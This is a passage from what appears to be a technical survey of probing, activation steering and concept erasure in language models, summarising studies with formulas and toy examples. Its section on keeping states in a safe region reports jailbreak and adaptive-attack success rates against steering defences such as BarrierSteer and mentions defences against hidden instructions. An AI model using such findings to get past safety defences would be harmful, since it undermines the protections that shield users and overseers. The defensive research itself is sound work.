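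The English-trained probe also worked in other languages. Wang and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one, so guessing would give 0.5. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe reached 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for output probability. Output probability was better at choosing the correct sentence from closely matched Dutch pairs, with 86% accuracy against the probe's 84%.

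These results are evidence of a grammaticality signal distinct from probability. They don't show that the models fail to express this signal in their answers, because no one asked the models whether the sentences were grammatical. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, and the probability it assigns to a sentence isn't meant to measure whether the sentence is grammatical.

### Factual knowledge

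*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) compares probes with outputs on the same task. It pairs every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and defines the model's knowledge of the fact, under a given scoring method, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is hidden if a score based on the model's internal states does better on this measure than every score based on its output probabilities.

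The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and had another language model mark the answers. They tried three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the tested model whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions.

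The probe ranked answers better than the output scores did in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When prompted to check answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being true, 0.98. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones.

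In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This limits how much the probe can help in practice. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the samples, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

A general tendency to say "True" too often cannot explain the gap, because the comparison is between answers to the same question. But the definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. Asking the model to check answers already worked much better than using the probability of generating them, so another way of asking might narrow the gap further, though a better probe might widen it.

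### A misplaced threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and asked whether a candidate conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid, and the others each differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even on argument structures absent from the probe's training data.

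If the model has to choose between "YES" and "NO", its answer depends only on the log-odds of "YES" against "NO", which equal (w_YES − w_NO) · z. Without any probe, these log-odds distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually got higher values, but invalid ones got positive values too, and the log-odds were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the threshold of zero with one of about 2.9, fitted on other argument structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the average log-odds to about zero.

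The log-odds had an AUC of 0.979 in Qwen3-4B and 0.980 in Qwen3-8B, while the probe had an AUC of 0.989 in both. Most of the information the probe detected was therefore also in the output probabilities.

The study also shows that the output can express a distinction even when the angle between the directions is large. In the smallest model, w_YES − w_NO had a cosine of only 0.19 with the difference between the average states for valid and invalid conclusions. Yet projecting the states onto w_YES − w_NO separated the two classes 75% as well as projecting them onto the probe's direction. Separation also depends on how much the states vary along a direction.

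A new threshold cannot help if the log-odds rank the cases in the wrong order. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A", the AUC of Qwen3-4B's log-odds fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed.

### Post-training and inverted answers

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found inverted rankings with ordinary answer words. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. In one task, the models judged whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock measured the ranking with d′, a threshold-independent rescaling of AUC that is 0 at chance and negative when the ranking is inverted.

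Probes placed two thirds of the way through the models had a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper texts and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own log-odds of "AI" against "human" often barely separated AI texts from human texts, or separated them in the wrong direction. For newspaper texts, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01, so it tended to favour "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. On identical prompts, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the model families.

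Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the answers of the Apertus 1.5 8B base model had a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, d′ was 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. In OLMo 2 7B, d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36.

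Laubrock trained a second probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones, where it tended to rank false statements above true ones in both base models. The models' answers may therefore have gone wrong because they depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not", although he did not check this statement by statement.

To locate the improvement, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned model into the base model at selected positions. At layer 16 of 32, copying only the states after the statement, at the request for a one-word answer, completely repaired the base model's answers. In OLMo 2, however, copying the states of the statement itself at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could use these new states correctly, so fine-tuning had changed how this model represented negated statements as well as how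 it answered questions about them. The probes did not reveal the change in representation because they could decode truth perfectly both before and after fine-tuning.

Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the direction of the answers. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgments about who wrote a news text. For comparison, he trained other models on the same texts with random labels.

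| Test texts | d′ with correct labels | d′ with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper texts | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Probes could read authorship about as well after this training as before, even in chat messages, where the fine-tuned models' own judgments were now worse than chance. Those judgments were probably wrong because features typical of AI news are more common in human chats than in AI chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also tended to rank human chats as more AI-like than AI chats, and its scores correlated with the fine-tuned models' answers at 0.68. The fine-tuned models had learned to express something they already represented, but it indicated AI authorship only in some kinds of text.

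### Does the model know but not say?

A probe may solve the task itself, using features that the model has not combined into a judgment. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the median probe. A probe's success on such texts therefore doesn't show that the model has worked out who wrote them. Villuri and colleagues found the same problem when models wrote their own conclusions, where ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did, or better.

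Researchers can answer this objection with carefully chosen test examples. Villuri and colleagues included some invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but with the roles swapped. The probe's AUC on these was 0.915 with the premises in the prompt and 0.592 without them. A linear probe could hardly compare a conclusion with its premises by itself, so the model must have done much of the comparison. Evidence that a probe transfers to new kinds of data also helps answer the objection. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements judged answers to MMLU exam questions better than probes trained on MMLU itself, so they had not merely learned the quirks of the test. But transfer is no guarantee, as the inverted chat rankings show.

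Probes also usually learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model gets only a question. Giving the model examples makes the comparison fairer. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports such a comparison for predicting which words a speaker stresses. A probe on Qwen3.8 27B reached 66.7% accuracy, while the same model with 500 examples in its prompt reached 62.0%, no better than guessing each word's most common label. In Laubrock's study, 16 examples improved the authorship answers in most models but left some still inverted. A lack of examples is a less likely explanation for these remaining gaps, but fitting a classifier may be a better way to learn from examples than reading them in a prompt.

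The way researchers elicit an output can also make a model appear to lack information that it represents. Qwen3-8B judged 84.8% of Villuri and colleagues' conclusions correctly when it could write freely, and 94.2% when its log-odds were used with a fitted threshold. The difference arose partly because 113 of its 1,200 free responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports a much larger gap in recognising parallel phrasing. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 out of 1, while prompting the same model scored 0.18. GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 when prompted, so a prompt can describe the task. On analogies between stories, probing and prompting open models both gave scores of about 0.35.

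*MedProb* (2026) reports, however, that better elicitation does not always close the gap. On questions about medical images, comparing the probabilities of the answer options gave 64.4% accuracy, and a probe gave 78.6%. Comparing probabilities rules out badly formatted answers as the explanation, but the probe's training on labels could still explain the gap. That training may also teach the probe which answers are common in the benchmark.

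Some gaps between probe and output remain under stricter controls, but they can be small. Qwen3-4B misjudged 82 of the argument conclusions that Villuri and colleagues tested, and a probe trained on other argument structures got 63.4% of these right. Probes also do little better than chance when the model probably does not represent the answer. When Qwen3-0.6B had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, the probe had an AUC of 0.58 and the log-odds had an AUC of 0.54.

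Even if a gap between probe and output remains after every control, it shows only that the information is present and that the tested output does not express it. Later layers might not use that information. To find out, researchers have to change or remove it and measure the effect on the output.

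## Moving a hidden state along a concept direction

Shafran and Geva give a formula for how the probability of any event changes when steering adds a small vector to a hidden state at any layer. The formula implies that a vector that raises an event's probability in one context can lower it in another.

### The change in an event probability

Suppose that adding a small vector v at some layer changes the logit of each token i by δᵢ. To first order, these changes are Jv, where J is the Jacobian of all the computation between that layer and the logits. Softmax then changes each probability by about

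Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(δᵢ − m), where m = Σⱼ pⱼδⱼ

A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average m. Let rᵢ be 1 for tokens in the event and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes over the event gives

ΔP ≈ Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ(δᵢ − m) = Cov(r, δ)

This is the covariance, under the current token probabilities, between membership of the event and the logit change. Since a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation,

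ΔP ≈ σ(δ) × σ(r) × Corr(r, δ)

Shafran and Geva call these factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how far the vector spreads apart the logits of plausible tokens. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the event's current probability. It peaks at 0.5 when P is one half and approaches zero when the event is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the logits of the event's tokens rise more than those of other tokens.

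In the toy model, J is the unembedding matrix. These are the values for the event "the next token is A":

| State | Added vector | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.211 | 0.500 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0.542 | 0.500 | −0.907 | −0.246 | −0.230 |
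| (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.708 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0.422 | 0.050 | 0.645 | 0.013 | 0.184 |

Adding the vector (1, −1) lowers the probability of A when the hidden state is (1, 0), where A competes with B, and raises it when the hidden state is (−1, 0), where C has nearly all the probability. In the last row, the formula gives the correct direction of the change but greatly underestimates its size, because capacity and responsiveness both grow as the hidden state moves.

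### Measurements in four models

Shafran and Geva tested the formula in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 50 concepts such as expressions of trust. They had GPT-4.1-mini complete 304 open-ended prefixes with and without each concept. They used these texts to identify the concept's tokens, compute the mean difference between hidden states with and without the concept, and train linear probes.

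Half the squared capacity approximates KL divergence at any layer, extending the approximation given earlier for the final layer. In a test that added random vectors of widely varying length at middle layers, the predicted KL divergence closely matched the measured one.

The output's sensitivity to changes in the hidden state is concentrated in a few directions. The effective number of directions measures this concentration, and equals n when n directions share all the sensitivity equally. Its median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the hidden size. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose with depth to between 37 and 97. The other directions still have a small effect on the output, and the sensitive directions differ from text to text. Compared with random vectors of the same length, mean differences had 90% more capacity and probe directions 38%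 more.

Token probabilities differ in how much they respond to steering, which limits the tokens it can promote. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Steering with random vectors produced the same pattern. Softmax explains much of this, since the first-order change in a token's probability is proportional to its current probability.

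Alignment varies more from text to text than the idea of a single "concept direction" suggests. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that most increases a concept's probability in each text. In most of the models, the directions for one concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. A direction taken from another text had less than a tenth of the alignment of the text's own direction in early layers, and at most 40% of it in later layers.

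The effect of steering also depends on the position where it is applied. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position had the highest capacity, but the direction for "green" had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at the earlier word had 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the probability of "green" at the end as steering at the final position.

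The main experiment added mean differences at the last eight positions of 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the gain in the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Where only alignment was low, steering lowered the concept's probability. The formula partly guarantees this pattern, because a product is small when one factor is small, and the lowest quarter for alignment can include negative correlations. But the experiment also provides evidence that real steering vectors roughly follow the local formula even though they are not infinitesimal.

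The results also suggest a way to improve probes for steering. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and trained a linear probe restricted to them. A language model scored the steered texts for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. Compared with ordinary probes, the combined score rose by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as mean differences, so much of the gain came from removing a disadvantage of ordinary probes.

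### Many states with one probe score

States with the same probe score β · z = c can give very different outputs. Ordinary steering moves along β to the nearest of these states in straight-line distance. Park and colleagues developed dual steering, which instead searches for the one whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original state's.

Suppose the toy model's hidden state is (0, 0), where all three tokens are equally likely, and the probe is β = (0, 1), which measures the log-odds of A against B. The target score is 4.

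| Method | New state | A | B | C | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | (0, 4) | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 1.04 |
| Dual steering | (−0.221, 4) | 0.655 | 0.012 | 0.333 | 0.88 |

Both methods make A about 55 times as likely as B. Ordinary steering also lowers the probability of C, which is unrelated to the probe, while dual steering leaves C at exactly one third.

The theorem behind this uses the average unembedding vector, weighted by the current probabilities:

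φ(z) = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ

The gradient of KL(p₀ ‖ p) with respect to the new state z is φ(z) − φ(z₀), where z₀ is the original state. At the closest state with the required score, this gradient has to be parallel to β, because otherwise a small step that kept the score could reduce the KL divergence further. Therefore

φ(z) = φ(z₀) + tβ for some number t

Ordinary steering adds β to the hidden state, and dual steering adds β to the average unembedding vector. In the toy model, the first coordinate of that average is 2 − 6p_C. Adding a multiple of (0, 1) doesn't change this coordinate, so the probability of C stays the same.

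This part of the theorem assumes only that a closest state exists, so it holds for any β, even one that measures nothing of interest. Park and colleagues also prove that dual steering preserves everything other than the concept as well as possible, but this requires two stronger assumptions. The vocabulary must contain pairs such as "father" and "mother", with the odds between the two words the same in every pair, and the probe must give the correct probability of the concept at every state. The toy model meets both conditions. Park and colleagues call the second one stringent because training on a finite dataset doesn't guarantee that the probe is accurate at states far from the data.

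The average unembedding vector cannot leave the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, so adding β to it directly can give a target that no state reaches. The algorithm therefore takes small steps s in the original space, each of which solves

(C + αI)s = β

and which it then rescales to a fixed length. Here C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities. The small term αI keeps the equation solvable when a few tokens hold almost all the probability.

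Tests on Gemma-3-4B included concepts such as changing verbs to their third-person form and English words to French. For a text ending in "to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". With ordinary steering, much of that probability went to unrelated tokens such as "to" partway through the shift. Dual steering also preserved unrelated probabilities better in the image–text model MetaCLIP-2. Ordinary steering sometimes preserved them well, typically when paired tokens, such as "maintain" and "maintains", already had nearly all the probability and the steering vector was a mean difference.

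The tests and the theorem concern the vector that enters softmax and the distribution at a single position. A state at a middle layer would still pass through the remaining layers before affecting the probabilities, and the theorem does not cover those layers.

### Directions for reading and for steering

The best probe for a concept may be a poor steering vector. For example, suppose a hidden state has the coordinates (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is unrelated variation between texts. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives s exactly, so the best probe is (1, −1). But if two texts differ only in the concept, their hidden states differ along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to a hidden state would raise s but also lower n.

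Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a whole family of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, and Σ describes how states vary among texts with the same label. A small λ gives a direction that avoids this variation, as a good probe does, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the example, if n has variance 1, the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −1).

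Experiments on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B compared directions at the strength where each caused the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, because a stronger push usually has a larger effect. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The mean difference was a worse probe, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes.

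How well the probe direction steered compared with the mean difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the margin between true and false answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. That advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when probing and steering used the same kind of text. The directions came from a formula, so probes trained in the usual way might give different results.

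Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards saying that they did not know the answer to a factual question. They called an error confident if the model repeated the wrong answer in at least four of five further samples, and uncertain if it did so in at most two. Steering turned an extra 18% to 44% of uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of confident ones. Low responsiveness could explain the difference, since a confident model gives the alternatives little probability before steering.

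In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 2B often made up answers to questions about fictional entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Yet a linear probe separated fictional from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Adding the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states made the model refuse less often. They also built a detection direction and a refusal direction from the unembedding vectors of a few words, and found that the cosine between the two directions was only 0.12.

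The cosine depends on small, hand-chosen sets of four or five tokens. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but they place "It" on opposite sides, so the overlap between the lists affects the cosine. Adding the detection direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Adding it after a 15-degree rotation towards the refusal direction raised refusals of subtle inventions to 60%, from 13% without steering, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. That test did not compare the rotated vector with the unrotated one, so it does not show how much the rotation contributed. In a separate test with 20 invented entities, all angles from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates between 80% and 90%.

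Galeone and colleagues used a single direction to both detect and change Gemma's output format. Gemma wrapped its JSON answers in code-block markers. The direction was the difference between the unembedding vectors of an opening brace and the code-block marker. It distinguished the two formats, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the markers from every answer, which none of 100 random directions did. This is close to the simplest case of transfer, because the vector directly changes the log-odds of the two tokens that decide the format, with few layers in between.

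Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine between a reading direction and a steering direction does not predict whether steering will work. Even for format, the mean difference between the two kinds of states was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked. Further support comes from Villuri and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that the output can express a distinction despite a low cosine.

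### When steering does nothing useful

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, the tendency of people to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B that separated settled outcomes from paper ones, including in new prompts. They then added this direction at five strengths, one of them negative, while the model chose a wager and a level of risk. The median change was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by 12 Swiss francs when they pushed towards "paper" and by 7 when they pushed equally hard towards "settled".

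It is unclear whether the model ignores this information or the steering was too weak to show an effect. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify the situations directly, steering only raised the share it called "settled" from 14% to 20%, and its accuracy stayed near chance. Some prompts in that test also contained the instructions twice. In the wager task, about a quarter of the prompts at each strength gave no usable comparison. Without steering, the model did not reproduce the human pattern, so there may have been no realization effect for the direction to control.

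A probe can also read a property from hidden states even when adding a vector can't produce that property. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic questions predicted whether its eventual answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including three trained adapters, and none consistently made the answers more accurate. These evaluations were small, but the result is plausible because a correct answer requires particular steps of reasoning, and a vector that marks reasoning as likely to succeed need not contain the missing step.

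Steering works more clearly for changing the language of a model's answers. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for directions along which hidden states vary most and chose the one that best separated English from Chinese. When this direction was added at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, 99.4% of the characters in answers to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. Pushing in the opposite direction produced almost entirely English answers to Chinese prompts. A direction also switched answers between English and Spanish, which share a script, so the effect did not depend on changing the script.

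The same kind of direction worked better at some layers than at others. Switching the output from English to Chinese was difficult at early layers and layer 12 but possible at layers 17 to 23, and steering at layer 24, the last one, often produced repetitive text. Removing the component along this direction had no effect on Chinese answers at early and middle layers, but at layer 24 it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. Srivastav chose the direction from those with high variance rather than training the most accurate classifier, which may partly explain why it steered well.

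### Keeping states inside a safe region

Instead of pushing every state by the same amount, a method can intervene only when a probe's score leaves an allowed range. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, calculate the shortest such move. If a score β · h is above a limit c, the new state is

h′ = h + ((c − β · h) / ‖β‖²)β

and its score is exactly c. If the score is already within the range, the state stays the same. For a probe that estimates the probability of toxic text, a limit of 0.5% corresponds to a score of −5.29.

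The formula guarantees the probe's score for the state at the layer where the method acts. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the guarantee extends to the text if, at every possible state, the probe gives the same score that the finished text would receive. They say such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice.

The experiments covered Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, with interventions at every layer after the eighth. The probe scores stayed within the chosen range. The number of toxic or negative texts fell monotonically as the target was lowered, but the relation was far from exact, and even the most extreme targets did not eliminate such texts. When the target was Spanish instead of English, the method worked almost perfectly on familiar kinds of text but not on computer code. A language classifier gave Gemma's outputs an average probability of being Spanish of 0.91 on familiar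 text and only 0.29 on code, even though the formula guaranteed the same probe scores in both cases.

*ARGUS* (2025), a defence against instructions hidden in the inputs of multimodal models, also calculates a push just strong enough to move a hidden state past a probe's boundary by a set margin. It first retrains the probe to make its weight vector parallel to the steering direction. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats the sequence of layers as a system that a controller adjusts step by step, and offers robustness guarantees. Both methods control hidden states, so their guarantees don't automatically extend to the text the model generates.

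One flat boundary may be too simple for a concept such as safety. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes the Safety Polytope, which sets several linear limits on features of the hidden state and classifies a state as safe if it satisfies all of them. In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace the flat boundaries with small neural networks and combine the networks' safety scores into a smooth function B that is never greater than the smallest score. A state therefore satisfies every constraint if B is at least zero.

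Their method chooses the step u from the previous token's state to the new one. It stays as close as possible to the step the model would have taken, subject to

∇B · u + αB ≥ 0

Inside the safe region, the condition limits how quickly the state can approach the boundary. Outside it, the violation must shrink at a rate set by α. In the main experiments α was 0.01, or about 1% per token, so even in theory an unsafe state need not become safe at once. The guarantee also relies on a linear approximation to the state's movement, and Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to representations and does not strictly extend to generated text.

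They measured how often nine kinds of attack produced harmful answers in four models. They had trained the safety functions on the same kinds of attack, but with different harmful requests. They also tried an adaptive attack, not used in training, that optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Nine attacks, undefended | Nine attacks, defended | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, defended |
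|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The defence worked much better against familiar attacks than the Safety Polytope, which left success rates of 8.0% in Gemma and 23.9% in Ministral. But the adaptive attack still succeeded against the defence more than half the time in Gemma. An attacker can look for states that the learned function wrongly classifies as safe, and the theorem does not protect against that error.

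In Qwen2-1.5B, strengthening enforcement by raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 56% to 38%. Even at 0.01, accuracy on school mathematics problems was about half that of the undefended model.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) uses a constraint that can leave output probabilities exactly unchanged, but only for harmless prompts. It adds a vector Mh to the current state h, and restricts the matrix M so that Mh is zero for states from harmless prompts. If Mh is exactly zero wherever the method acts, the model computes the same probabilities as it would without steering. This guarantee covers new prompts only if their states lie in the span of the harmless states used to set the restriction. For harmful prompts, training has to find an M that produces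 refusals, and the restriction does not guarantee that training will succeed.

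## Removing a concept from hidden states

Concept erasure changes hidden states until no probe in a chosen class can detect a concept, whereas steering pushes a hidden state towards or away from the concept. Some researchers use erasure to get predictions that don't depend on an attribute such as gender. Others use it to test whether a model relies on a property that a probe can detect, by erasing the property and measuring how much the output changes. Both uses assume that the output can't depend on a concept that no probe in the class can detect, which is false for linear probes.

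### Equal class means

Hidden states are linearly guarded against a concept if no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a probe that always gives the same answer. This must hold for every convex loss function, including the log loss that researchers normally use to train probes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that hidden states are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same average hidden state.

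One direction of the proof assumes that all classes have the same average state. A linear probe's average score over each class then equals its score at that state. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss over each class is at least the loss at that score. A constant probe that always gives that score therefore does at least as well.

Shrinking the difference between the averages is not enough to remove a concept, because a new probe can undo the rescaling. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested an edit that shrinks some directions without deleting them, and new probes averaged 0.893 accuracy both before and after the edit.

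### Iterative projection and LEACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The method trains a linear probe for the concept, deletes the component of every state along the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

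The state (s + n, n) from the previous section, where s is the concept and n is unrelated variation, helps explain why INLP needs so many rounds. Deleting the best probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves both coordinates equal to n + s/2, so the class averages still differ. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which removes n along with s.

Mean projection instead deletes the direction between the class averages. In the example, this direction is (1, 0). Deleting it leaves (0, n), so one step is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection removed the concept from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the vectors less.

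LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", preserves still more. For a concept with two classes, its formula is

h′ = h − kΔ, where k = (Δ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (Δ · Σ⁻¹Δ)

Here μ is the average state, Δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. LEACE uses both kinds of direction that Sadeghi and Becker compared. It measures the concept along the probe direction Σ⁻¹Δ, then subtracts it along the mean difference Δ. If s averages zero in the example, LEACE produces (n, n), removing s and leaving n intact. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit, with or without an offset, achieves guardedness with a smaller average squared change.

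### Two-class and multiclass predictions

Erasing a concept from the normalised state makes the average log-odds of any two tokens the same for every class of the concept, because log-odds are linear in that state. Erasing gender, for example, makes the average log-odds of "doctor" against "nurse" equal for texts about men and texts about women, but the average probability of each word can still differ.

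*Null It Out* argued that a linear last layer cannot use a concept if its inputs are linearly guarded. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) found that this argument holds for some two-class predictions but fails with more classes.

In the two-class case, the predictor outputs only whether a linear function of the state exceeds a threshold. Guessing the concept from that output amounts to using a thresholded linear probe, so if no such probe can predict the concept, the output can't reveal it either. The paper also shows that if both classes of the concept are equally common and no linear probe's accuracy exceeds 50% by more than ε, the share of positive predictions differs between the classes by at most 2ε. For example, if the best probe is 52% accurate, the difference is at most four percentage points.

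A softmax over four tokens can reveal a linearly guarded concept almost perfectly. Suppose the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label 1, the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 0, and all four are equally common. Both labels have the average state (0, 0), so a linear probe trained with log loss assigns label 1 a probability of one half at every state. The four tokens have unembedding vectors equal to three times these states: P = (3, 3), Q = (−3, −3), R = (3, −3) and S = (−3, 3).

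| State | Label | Most likely token | Probability of P or Q | Log-odds of P against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | P | 0.995 | 6 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | Q | 0.995 | −6 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | R | 0.005 | −6 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | S | 0.005 | 6 |

The log-odds of P against R average zero for both labels, as the guarantee requires. But the probability of "P or Q" is 99.5% for label 1 and 0.5% for label 0. P is likely in only one of the two label-1 states and Q only in the other, so the sum of their probabilities is high in both.

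Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove more generally that if flat boundaries divide the space of states into regions that each contain only one label, some softmax classifier with enough classes reveals the label almost perfectly. They also tested this on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They used the RLACE method to erase gender from its final hidden states for short biographies, then trained softmax classifiers so that the predicted class would reveal gender. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost completely. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed much less about it.

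The four states also show that equal averages are not enough to satisfy the condition of the two-class theorem. The rule "x + y is greater than 1" selects only (1, 1), so it selects half of the label-1 states and none of the label-0 states. As a probe, it classifies three of the four states correctly. LEACE's guarantee concerns average loss, so by itself it doesn't prevent even a two-class prediction from depending on the concept.

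GPT-2's softmax has far more classes than a counterexample like this needs. But its unembedding vectors come from training on ordinary text and were not chosen to reveal an erased concept, so experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

If the erasure happens at a middle layer, later layers can make the concept linearly readable again before the softmax, because their feed-forward networks contain nonlinear neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs x + y − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same with −x − y − 1. Their outputs sum to 1 for both label-1 states and to 0 for both label-0 states. If the layer writes this sum into the residual stream, a linear probe can read the label.

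### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's hidden states and measures the effect on predictions, to test whether the model uses that property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden states. Because any deletion can hurt predictions, they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels of the removed property and retrained the output step to see whether accuracy recovered.

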